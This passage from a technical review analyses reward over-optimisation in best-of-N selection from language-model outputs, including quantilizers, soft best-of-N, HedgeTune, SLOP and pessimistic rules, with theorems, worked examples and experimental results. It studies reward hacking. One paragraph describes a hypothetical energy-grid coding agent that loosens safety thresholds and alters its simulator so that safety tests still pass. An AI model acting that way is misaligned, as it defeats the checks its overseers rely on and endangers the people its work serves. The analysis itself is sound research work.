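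Everitt and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and its softmax version chooses actions at random but is more likely to choose higher-valued ones. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

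| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agent did better throughout, but its results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of up to 0.45. The formula recommends δ = 0.8 here, but that threshold did worst of the three when there were one or two goal tiles. Most tiles in this gridworld were nearly worthless, so good states were not plentiful in the required sense.

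Randomness alone doesn't protect against a fault that many options share. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to the same corrupt state. Softmax chooses among actions, so it almost always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantilizer that chooses among states picks the good one half the time. Similarly, if most of the highest-scoring letters to a landlord cite an invented regulation, each in different words, a letter chosen at random from them will probably cite it too. The factor-N limit still applies, because it depends on how often the base model produces any version of the fault.

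Everitt and colleagues treat quantilizing as a fallback for when better information isn't available. If the agent can check a state's reward from a safe state, or from enough other states that accurate reports outnumber corrupt ones, it can learn the true rewards and no longer needs to limit its search.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent before it could safely maximise its proxy reward. In their model, a policy leads to an outcome, and both the true and proxy rewards depend only on that outcome. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

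They measure the information the proxy gives the agent about true reward as mutual information, in bits. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the designer conveys all of this information in a fixed-length message, the message must be at least that many bits long. A human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues supply at most 300,000 bits. A reward model built on a pretrained language model also contains whatever that model learned about human preferences from its training text.

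The definition of catastrophe depends on two baselines:

- The best policy that uses no information about the environment or the true reward. Marklund and colleagues compare it to a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little harm.
- The result of skilfully maximising an arbitrary objective. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

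Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T somewhere between these baselines. Let b be the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation, and let p be the largest attainability of any outcome. Attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent can bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments. If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and also independent of which outcomes are attainable, then average true reward can reach T only if

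bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))]

With T = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable in more than one environment in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and if the limit is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion.

A simplified version of the paper's argument shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a fraction b is safe. The outcomes fall into L equally large groups, and the environment makes one group attainable at random. The designer must fix the proxy without knowing which one. A capable agent will then bring about the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so a safe outcome must usually score highest in each group. With an arbitrary proxy, the top outcome is safe with probability b. Raising this probability to T takes at least 2.3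 bits per group in the example, and because rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another. The total is therefore at least 2.3L bits, where L equals 1/p.

The theorem limits average true reward, so it doesn't imply that every such agent causes a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues prove it even for proxies that equal the expected true reward given the designer's information. This is consistent with the earlier result that wider search can't lower average true reward when the score is a correct conditional mean, because their agent ignores a further piece of evidence. In their model, ordinary behaviour tends to produce much better outcomes than a random choice among attainable ones, so if ordinary behaviour would lead to an outcome, that is a reason to expect the outcome to be safe. A proxy fixed in advance leaves out this evidence, and staying close to a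 base model restores some of it.

### When limited search beats no search

A second theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents under a KL penalty. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that budget, optimised at the right strength, beats the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

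The proof constructs a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a very small number and adding independent normal noise. The small multiplier keeps the information within the budget. Suppose the agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and shifts slightly towards those with higher expected proxy reward. True reward initially changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy across the mixture. This covariance is positive on average for the constructed proxy, so a small enough shift must help.

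The same calculation works for any proxy that has positive covariance with the true objective under the base model, so the theorem is more relevant to practice than its artificial proxy suggests. It is consistent with OpenAI's finding that even best-of-4 clearly improved human preference. But the theorem doesn't show how large the gain is, when further optimisation becomes harmful, or whether a particular trained reward model meets the covariance condition. A developer would learn more from a small labelled sample than from the theorem.

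### How far the theorem fits a language model

If the outcome is a single written answer to one fixed request, a language model can produce any answer, so attainability is 1. The theorem then requires only about 2.3 bits in the example, because the designer needs to identify only one good answer. The requirement grows when requests vary. With a million equally likely requests, a particular answer to a particular request is attainable only one time in a million, so the requirement rises to 2.3 million bits.

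That figure holds only if rewards are independent across requests, which is clearly wrong for language. Aouad and colleagues trained their proxies on one set of prompts and still obtained better answers on others, which shows that information about one request helps with another. Their search was limited, so this doesn't test what an unlimited maximiser would do.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a version in which outcomes are grouped into cells with equal rewards. They argue that the requirement would still be very large, but their argument relies on a special case in which outcomes in the same cell are attainable in the same environments. This assumption seems too strong for broad cells. For example, "the letter is polite and contains no false claims" describes a huge number of letters, and a capable model can write at least one of them for almost any request. If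 the cells are this broad, p is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to a few bits.

Best-of-N also differs from the agent in the theorem because it can only choose among the candidates it draws. The factor-N limit on harm therefore holds even if the proxy contains no information about true reward. The theorem becomes relevant only when N is so large that selection reliably finds the highest-scoring output the base model can produce. But a trained language model, unlike an untrained network, can already write convincing falsehoods or dangerous code, so a developer can't assume, as the theory does, that the starting point is safe.

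The theorem fits best when a capable agent pursues a fixed objective over a long period. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Protective shutdowns cause most outages, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but the agent might find others. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that, instead of limiting the agent's capabilities, designers could update its objective as it works, through human feedback and questions about outcomes it is unsure of.

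## Softer selection rules and how to tune them

A cap on N reduces the number of candidates, but the highest-scoring one still wins every time. Soft best-of-N instead draws the winner at random from the N candidates, with higher-scoring ones likelier. Candidate i, with score s_i, wins with probability

e^(βs_i) / (e^(βs_1) + e^(βs_2) + … + e^(βs_N))

The setting β controls how much the score counts. With β = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the user gets an ordinary output of the base model. As β grows without limit, the rule approaches plain best-of-N.

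Suppose three drafts score 1, 2 and 6. With β = 0.5, the exponentials of β times each score are 1.65, 2.72 and 20.09, which give selection probabilities of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82. If the scores equal true reward, plain best-of-N yields 6 and the soft rule averages 5.22, which is 0.78 lower. If the 6 is an error and that draft has a true reward of 0, plain best-of-N yields 0 and the soft rule averages 0.29.

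Softening therefore helps here only if the chance of an error is above 73%. At that point the top-scoring draft has an expected value of about 1.6, and the developer would do better than softening by always taking the draft that scored 2. A random choice averages over the candidates, so it can never beat the candidate with the highest expected true reward. It can beat a rule that always takes the top-scoring candidate, but only where the top score is often wrong.

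Unlike plain best-of-N, the soft rule depends on the gaps between the scores as well as their order, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Theoretical work usually avoids this dependence by replacing each score with its rank u.

### Favouring candidates that resemble the others

An earlier method, from *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai et al., 2024), kept the hard maximum but added to the score a term that favours candidates close to the rest of the sample. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), the term is meant to keep the Wasserstein distance from the base model small. This distance is the smallest average change to the outputs of one distribution that would turn it into the other. If a rule returns a single text, the distance is the average dissimilarity between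 that text and the base model's outputs, which can be estimated from the other candidates.

A letter to the landlord that cites a regulation no other draft mentions would lose points under this rule. But if most drafts cite the same invented regulation, the closeness term would raise their scores. Jinnai and colleagues also tried a variant that adds the candidate's log-probability under the base model, which penalises texts that are improbable under that model rather than texts that differ from the other drafts.

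### How β limits the shift from the base model

Soft best-of-N approximates exponential tilting, the policy that has the highest mean proxy score for a given KL divergence from the base model. Tilting makes an output with proxy score s e^(βs)/Z times as likely as it was under the base model, where Z is the average of e^(βs) over all the outputs that model can produce. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, so soft best-of-N in effect estimates it from the N candidates.

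Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* that the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the soft rule shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A short argument gives an explicit bound:

KL(ideal ‖ soft) ≤ log(1 + χ²/N)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the ideal policy from the base model.

1. Let w = e^(βs)/Z be the density ratio of an output under tilting. When that output is one of the N candidates, the expected average of e^(βs) over them is Z × (1 + (w−1)/N).
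2. By Jensen's inequality, the soft rule makes the output at least w/(1 + (w−1)/N) times as likely as the base model does. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies is therefore at most log(1 + (w−1)/N).
3. Averaging this over the ideal policy's outputs and applying Jensen's inequality again gives the bound, because w−1 averages χ² over those outputs.

If the scores are ranks and β = 10, χ² is about 4, so the gap is at most 0.04 nats with 100 candidates and 0.004 with 1,000. A small gap shows only closeness to the ideal policy for the proxy score. If that score is wrong, the ideal policy also favours the wrong outputs, and approximating it more closely is no safer.

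With ranks as scores, β also acts like a cap on N. Tilting makes the highest-ranked output β/(1 − e^(−β)) times as likely, which for β = 10 is almost exactly 10, the same factor as for best-of-10. The mean rank of the selected output is also similar, at 0.90 for the soft rule and 0.91 for best-of-10. In the earlier example, one letter in 10,000 contains an invented regulation and outranks every draft without one. Soft best-of-1,000 with β = 10 returns such a letter about 0.1% of the time, as best-of-10 does, against 9.5% for plain best-of-1,000. Best-of-10 therefore gives the same protection against this rare fault as the soft rule, with a hundredth of the computation.

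Raw scores have no such ceiling below N. If the invented regulation adds ten points to a letter's score, then at β = 1 that letter is 22,000 times as likely to be selected as an otherwise identical one in the same draw.

### A random number of candidates

Soft best-of-N is awkward to tune because it has two settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. It draws one candidate plus a random number of extras, taken from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring candidate. With μ = 9, it draws ten candidates on average, typically between seven and thirteen.

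The winner ranks below u if the guaranteed candidate does, which has probability u, and if no extra candidate ranks above u, which has probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the density ratio

(1 + μu) e^(−μ(1−u))

This ratio is largest at u = 1, where it equals 1 + μ, the average number of candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at the same mean rank, Best-of-Poisson has at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than exponential tilting. The excess for plain best-of-N is also small, at most 0.023 nats (at N = 3) and 0.005 at N = 10. Best-of-Poisson's practical advantage is that μ can take any value, whereas N must be a whole number. It gives no extra protection against errors in the highest scores, because it still returns the highest-scoring candidate in every draw.

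### When there is only one peak

Khalaf and colleagues say that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward under best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson has at most one turning point as the search widens. If so, the average either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

The claim is false as stated. Suppose outputs have a true reward of 1 if they rank in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-N is then 0.5^N + 0.99^N − 0.9^N, which falls from 0.59 at N = 1 to 0.37 at N = 3, rises to 0.71 at N = 25, and falls back to 0.37 at N = 100. The proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

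A narrower claim does hold. If the calibration curve rises up to some rank and then falls, the average true reward of best-of-N has at most one peak as N grows. Gui and colleagues showed this with a rescaling argument, which also works for Best-of-Poisson. The slope of Best-of-Poisson's average true reward in μ is the value of one more candidate, averaged over the possible numbers of candidates. A larger μ puts more weight on larger numbers, where an extra candidate lowers the true reward, so this average also has at most one peak.

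### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the setting at which the slope of average true reward is zero. For best-of-N the equation is

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

where Q(u) is again the calibration curve. A slightly larger N moves probability from ranks below e^(−1/N) to ranks above it, and the equation finds the N at which this stops helping.

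In the earlier example, Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile and 0 above it. The equation becomes N(N+1) = −1/log 0.99, or about 99.5, so N = 9.49. This agrees with the earlier result that 9 and 10 candidates tie for best.

For soft best-of-N, the equation requires the covariance between true reward and rank to average zero. The method computes the covariance within each set of candidates, weighting each candidate by its chance of being picked. Raising β helps as long as higher-ranked candidates tend to have higher true reward under this weighting. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their single-peak guarantee doesn't cover this rule and that standard estimates of its density were numerically unstable.

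HedgeTune needs a set of outputs with both a proxy score and a true reward, but it doesn't need the language model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting the true rewards once, from a language-model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Any errors in those rewards carry over into the tuned setting.

The equation can also give the wrong N if the curve turns more than once. In the counterexample above, the equation has two solutions, near N = 3.4 and N = 24.7, and the smaller one is at a trough. A developer who has the labels can avoid this by calculating the average true reward for every N and choosing the N with the highest average, which is how the caps were chosen in the labelled audits.

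### Tests of HedgeTune

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a Pythia language model and treated one reward model's scores as true reward. Their proxy kept these scores for most summaries but reversed the relationship among the best ones, so that a better summary got a lower score. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N with roughly 50 or more candidates.

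This compares the two rules at the same N. A developer who can tune β can also tune N, so the fairer comparison is with plain best-of-N at its peak. Khalaf and colleagues made that comparison with trained reward models. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human comparisons, supplied the true reward for 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either exact labels or 25% random errors. Where true reward rose and then fell, the tuned soft rule reached the same peak as plain best-of-N and then stayed almost level as N increased, so a mistake in choosing N no longer mattered much. A tuned soft rule also had no real advantage over a cap in the programming audit by Gui and colleagues.

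Over-optimisation was worse with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, so the best settings were N = 1 or β = 0. In a few others, true reward fell or stayed flat before rising at large N, and a tuning method that stops at the first bad sign would miss that rise.

The tests used about ten million gold scores, 12,600 for each of 800 prompts. A developer using human judgements might have a few thousand in total. Out of 1,000 labelled outputs, only about ten lie in the top 1%, and the choice between an N of 50 and an N of 200 depends on that top 1%. In the final version of the paper, Khalaf and colleagues also report better trade-offs on mathematics and reasoning tasks.

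### When softening has the lower regret bound

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, ask when softening provably limits the damage from a faulty score. They measure regret, here the true reward lost relative to always giving the best possible answer, with true rewards and scores both between 0 and 1. When N is large, their upper bounds on regret are

- plain best-of-N: √ε_max × (√C_proxy + √C_true)
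- soft best-of-N: √ε_β × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + (log C_true)/β

Here ε_max is the largest squared scoring error on any output. ε_β is an average squared error that gives large errors more weight as β rises, so it lies between the ordinary average and ε_max. C_proxy is 1 divided by the base model's chance of producing an output with the top proxy score, and C_true is the same for true reward.

Softening thus replaces the worst error in the bound with a milder average and adds a penalty for not fully pursuing the score. The resulting bound is lower than the hard maximum's when errors are large but rare. For example, suppose the score is off by 0.2 on 1% of outputs and exact on the rest, and a quarter of outputs share the top value on each scale. The bound is then 0.8 for the hard maximum and about 0.16 for the soft rule with β near 32.

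The paper's bound makes the hard maximum look worse than it is. With many candidates, plain best-of-N returns an output with the top score of 1. If no score is off by more than 0.2, that output has a true reward of at least 0.8, so the regret is at most 0.2. This simpler bound is always at most half as large as the paper's bound for the hard maximum. Softening still has a slightly better guarantee in the example. But if only one output in a hundred has the top value, the soft bound is above 0.4 for every β, and the hard maximum has the better guarantee. A language model's best possible output is usually far rarer than one in a hundred, so the theory gives little numerical support for softening when selecting among language model outputs.

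The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and up to 256 candidates. A language-model judge rated how harmless the chosen answers were. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline. Switching to a stronger reward model helped far more than softening the choice. Ratings with the weak model all lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, whereas with the stronger one they rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8.

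### SLOP: weighting several models

The rules so far take one score as given and decide how far to trust it. Wang and colleagues also let the base model's own probabilities count. Their ideal policy gives an output a probability proportional to

p^α × e^(βs)

where p is its probability under the base model. With α = 1 this is ordinary exponential tilting. A larger α favours outputs the base model considers likely, as lowering its sampling temperature would, and α = 0 ignores the base model's preferences altogether.

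The same form works with any number of models. Each model's score, a log-probability for a language model or a reward for a reward model, gets its own weight. Wang and colleagues call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. In practice, one language model generates N candidates, and the soft rule chooses among them using the weighted total of their scores. The rule subtracts one from that language model's weight because its probabilities already affected which candidates appeared.

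To set the weights, the researchers take a small set of questions with known answers and generate candidates for each. They can then calculate each candidate's chance of selection under any weights, and use those chances to calculate the expected share of correct answers. They start with every weight at 1 and use gradient ascent to adjust the weights in small steps to raise that share. An optional penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit.

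In a test on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, the base model LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled an answer and 66.1% when it gave its most likely one. Wang and colleagues paired it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could vary, and used 200 questions to calibrate the weights on the base model (α) and the reward model (β). On the other 4,041 questions, the combination generally did better than either model alone. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, calibration made β negative, so a high score counted against an answer and the combination's accuracy rose again. When they fixed α at 1 and did not allow β to be negative, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune, β fell to zero in that range.

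They combined four small language models on school mathematics problems, without a separate reward model. They calibrated on 200 problems and tested on 1,119. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200.

| Model writing the answers | One answer | All weights 1 | Calibrated, soft choice | Calibrated, top candidate | Best plain best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
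| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Once the weights were calibrated, taking the top candidate beat the soft choice with every writing model. So the improvement came from a better score, and the randomness slightly reduced accuracy. The last column is a demanding comparison because it shows whichever uncalibrated score turned out best. With the two weakest writing models, calibration put by far the most weight on Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model. A single answer from Phi-3.5-mini was right more often than any selection among the other models' answers, so a developer who can run it should also use it to write the answers.

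### What labels add

A developer can fix β, draw a Poisson number of candidates or favour typical drafts using only the candidates and their scores, without knowing any true rewards. In the mathematics test, even the uncalibrated pool with all weights at 1 gained 8 to 12 percentage points over a single answer from each of the three weaker writers. Calibration with a hard choice added another 5 to 10 points.

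Without labels, though, a developer can't tell whether to trust the score. If true reward falls steadily as the score rises, every positive β does worse than a random draw, and softening only reduces the loss. Four of the reward models in the programming audit were close to this situation. With labels, a developer would know to set β to zero or, as in the ScienceQA test, reverse the score.

Calibration, like the labelled audits, can miss rare faults. Two hundred problems with 200 answers each give 40,000 labelled answers, which would probably not include a fault that occurs once in 100,000. To guard against such a fault, the developer still has to limit N or apply β to ranks, and set the limit or β according to how much harm is tolerable.

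## Pessimistic selection and the case for plain best-of-N

In plain best-of-N, raising N produces more good candidates but also makes selection favour scoring errors more strongly. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that can use more computation without adding risk. They also worked out how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect score.

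Their analysis concerns a single request, with true reward and proxy score both between 0 and a maximum R. It uses three quantities:

- The scoring error ε is the square root of the mean squared difference between score and true reward, measured on the base model's own outputs.
- Regret is the true reward lost on average, compared with some better policy for answering the request. The comparison policy might, for example, always give a correct answer.
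- Coverage, C, measures how far that better policy is from the base model. It is the density ratio between the two, averaged over the better policy's outputs, and it equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. A low value is good.

If the base model is right 10% of the time and the comparison policy returns only the base model's correct answers, in their usual proportions, each correct answer becomes ten times as likely, so C is 10.

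Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can avoid regret in every case. For any rule and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case where regret is at least ε√C/4. Only a more accurate score (smaller ε) or a base model that produces good answers more often (smaller C) lowers this limit.

### How best-of-N amplifies the error

As before, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the winner's mean error. In terms of ε and the chi-squared divergence χ² of best-of-N, the limit is

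ε × √(1 + χ²) = ε × N/√(2N−1)

For large N this is about ε√(N/2).

With some scores, the winner's mean error comes close to this limit. Suppose true reward runs from 0 to 1, and the score is exact except on the top-scoring 1% of outputs, where it is 0.5 too high. Then ε is 0.05. With 100 candidates, the winner comes from the faulty 1% in 63% of cases, so its mean error is 0.32, compared with a limit of 0.35.

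The regret bound for best-of-N, leaving out constant factors, is

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + ε√N

The first term covers the risk that no candidate is good enough, and the second covers over-optimisation. The best N grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), and the remaining regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3). To reduce guaranteed regret tenfold, a developer would need a scoring error about 32 times smaller, compared with ten times smaller under a rule that matched the theoretical limit.

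Huang and colleagues prove that for every N there is a case in which best-of-N has the slower rate, with regret of about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. But the hard case can differ for each N, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a developer with labelled answers could find an N that works well for a particular task.

Best-of-N also has a better guarantee when the largest density ratio of the comparison policy is small. Regret then shrinks in proportion to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. This applies to questions with right and wrong answers, because in the example above every correct answer has the same ratio of 10. The largest ratio can be much larger than the average, C, when the comparison policy occasionally returns outputs that are very rare under the base model. If it gives 1% of its probability to outputs that the base model produces once in 100,000 attempts, the largest ratio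 is 1,000 but C is only about 11.

### InferenceTimePessimism, step by step

The rule that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, aims at the policy that maximises

mean proxy score − (λ/2) × chi-squared divergence from the base model

A larger λ means more caution. The best policy multiplies the probability of an output with score s by

w = max(0, (s − t)/λ)

where the threshold t makes w average 1 over the base model's outputs. The policy never returns an output that scores below t. Above t, each extra point of score adds the same amount to the density ratio, whereas in exponential tilting each extra point multiplies it. An extreme score therefore has much less influence.

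No one can compute t exactly for a language model, so the rule estimates it from samples:

1. Draw N candidates from the base model and score them.
2. Find the t for which w averages 1 over these candidates. This is quick once the scores are in order.
3. Draw N more candidates and go through them one at a time. Accept a candidate with probability (s − t)/(R − t), or never if s is below t, and return the first one accepted.
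4. If the rule accepts none of them, return one further draw from the base model without any selection.

For the same three drafts, with scores of 1, 2 and 6, setting λ = 2 and R = 6 gives a threshold of t = 1, since the weights 0, 0.5 and 2.5 average 1. The rule always rejects the first draft, accepts the second 20% of the time and always accepts the third. If the three drafts are equally common, it selects the third 83% of the time and the second 17%. Soft best-of-N with β = 0.5 selected the third 82% of the time, the second 11% and the first 7%. With λ = 1, the threshold rises to 3 and the rule can select only the third draft.

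The rule is pessimistic about large shifts in general. It doesn't try to judge whether a particular candidate looks unfamiliar, as novelty penalties do.

### Why more samples do not raise the risk

For the ideal policy, with t known exactly, a short proof bounds the regret. Let C_w be the pessimistic policy's own coverage, meaning 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the base model. The regret has three parts:

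1. The score may underrate the comparison policy, by at most ε√C on average. This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again.
2. The comparison policy may have a higher mean score than the pessimistic policy. But the pessimistic policy has the highest score after the penalty, so the difference is at most (λ/2)(C − C_w).
3. The score may overrate the pessimistic policy, by at most ε√C_w. This is never more than (λ/2)C_w + ε²/(2λ).

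Adding the parts cancels C_w and leaves

regret ≤ ε√C + λC/2 + ε²/(2λ)

Setting λ = ε/√C gives a bound of 2ε√C, which is within a factor of eight of the limit that applies to every rule. This bound does not depend on N. Drawing more samples only makes the estimate of t more accurate and the rule more likely to accept a candidate before the samples run out.

The ideal policy also makes no output more than 1 + R/λ times as likely, so a rare fault stays rare. If R/λ is 10, the factor is at most 11, whereas exponential tilting with β = 1/λ can make an output 22,000 times as likely. Exact rejection sampling from the tilted policy could take a similar number of draws.

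*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* states in its plain-language ICML summary that adding computation never hurts quality. According to a footnote in the paper, however, true reward may fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, though it will not fall below that level. The guaranteed level can be very low. With ε = 0.05, R = 1 and λ = 0.001, the last term of the bound is 1.25, which is more than the entire range of true reward. The developer still has to choose λ well, and the best choice depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

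The stronger guarantee requires more samples. With the best λ, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε^(2/3) for well-tuned best-of-N. Huang and colleagues prove that any rule with the stronger guarantee needs about 1/ε samples.

### A small advantage in the experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on school and competition mathematics, and on college-level multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. Four language models each generated about 20,000 answers per question, and four reward models scored them. The table shows results for two of the language models. Each cell gives the result for InferenceTimePessimism first, then the result for best-of-N with N = 8,192.

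| Base model and task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, competition mathematics | 10.3 / −20.1 | 46.2 / 47.5 | 129.6 / 133.1 | 91.4 / 102.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, school mathematics | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, competition mathematics | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

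*Percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer from the base model.*

The pessimistic rule did better in 28 of the study's 44 combinations, worse in 15, and tied in one. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The advantage was most consistent with OASST, the smallest reward model, where the rule did better in ten of eleven combinations and tied in the other. With ArmoRM, the largest, it did better in only four of eleven.

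Even this comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best λ for each combination but kept N at 8,192. They acknowledge that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen. The pessimistic rule is therefore useful mainly to a developer who can tune λ but might otherwise set N far too high.

They attribute this to every task having right and wrong answers, a setting where the theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference where quality comes in degrees, such as when someone grades the whole proof and not just the final answer, but left testing this for later work.

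### Judging a rule by its win rate

Adam Block, who co-wrote the paper, later helped defend best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that mean true reward is often the wrong measure. For most chat answers, nobody observes a numerical true reward, only which of two answers a person or a language model prefers.

They therefore judge a rule by its win rate, the chance that its output is truly better than a random output of the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. They judge the scorer by its pairwise error, δ, the share of pairs of base-model outputs that the score puts in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if the score ties the two outputs but the true reward doesn't, or the reverse.

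Neither δ nor ε limits the other. If every score is ten times the true reward, δ is zero but ε can be huge. Here ε is misleading, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which candidate wins. Conversely, if 90% of outputs have almost the same true reward, tiny random errors in the score can give a δ of at least 20% even though ε is close to zero.

The case for best-of-N rests on the fact that it makes no output more than N times as likely. The chance that the score and the true reward disagree about a comparison between the winner and an ordinary output is therefore at most Nδ.

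The second step concerns how well N candidates can imitate the comparison policy. Sriraman and Block measure the part of that policy's probability that exceeds M times the base model's probability. In the example where the comparison policy gives 1% of its probability to once-in-100,000 outputs, this excess is 0.9% for M = 100. Giving up 0.9% of the policy's probability can lower its win rate by at most 0.9 percentage points, however good the missing outputs are. The resulting bound on the loss in win rate, apart from a constant factor, is

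N δ log(1/δ) + excess at M, with M = N/log(1/δ)

They also prove that every rule has a case in which its loss is at least a constant times the smallest value of Mδ plus the excess at M. With the right N, best-of-N matches this to within a logarithmic factor. (Sriraman and Block mostly call it simply optimal.)

Best-of-N's worst cases under mean reward involve rare outputs that are far better or worse than the rest. These outputs matter much less under win rate, because an overwhelming win counts no more than a narrow one.

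The bound explains why best-of-N is hard to beat, but its guarantee is weak in practice. If a reward model puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order, Nδ reaches 0.5 at N = 5. A random draw already has a win rate of 50%, so for N ≥ 5 the theorem doesn't guarantee that best-of-N does better than a random draw.

### Removing the decline at large N

A win rate can also collapse if N is too large. The earlier score, which ranks 99% of outputs correctly but puts a worthless 1% at the top, has a pairwise error of only 2%. Yet its best-of-N win rate is 82% at N = 10, 37% at N = 100 and about 0.5% at N = 1,000, because at that size the selected output is almost always worthless.

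Sriraman and Block remove the decline by penalising only the probability that exceeds M times the base model's. They set the penalty per unit of excess probability at R, the highest possible score, so going over the limit never raises the expected score after the penalty. The best policy is then Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they present it as a new variant of best-of-N. In practice, the developer picks at random from the top N/M of N candidates.

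Their contribution is a guarantee on the quantilizer's win rate. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is at most

Mδ + excess at M + 1/N

and a larger N only reduces the last term. In the example with M = 10, choosing at random from the best 100 of 1,000 candidates gives a win rate of 86%. Choosing from the best 1,000 of 10,000 gives the same. The best that plain best-of-N can do with any N is 82%.

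The rule uses only the order of the scores, whereas InferenceTimePessimism depends on their size. Sriraman and Block prove that this dependence can hurt its win rate. For any factor, there is a case in which the pessimistic rule, even with its best λ, loses that many times as much win rate as choosing at random from the top fraction. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Since M also needs tuning, they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless a developer particularly needs protection from a large N.

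Many benchmarks measure the win rate against a strong model such as GPT-4 instead of against the base model. The guarantees then get worse by a factor L, the largest ratio of the strong model's probability for an answer to the base model's. For long answers from a much stronger model, L is probably enormous, so the guarantees are of little use for those benchmarks.

### Why the two papers do not contradict each other

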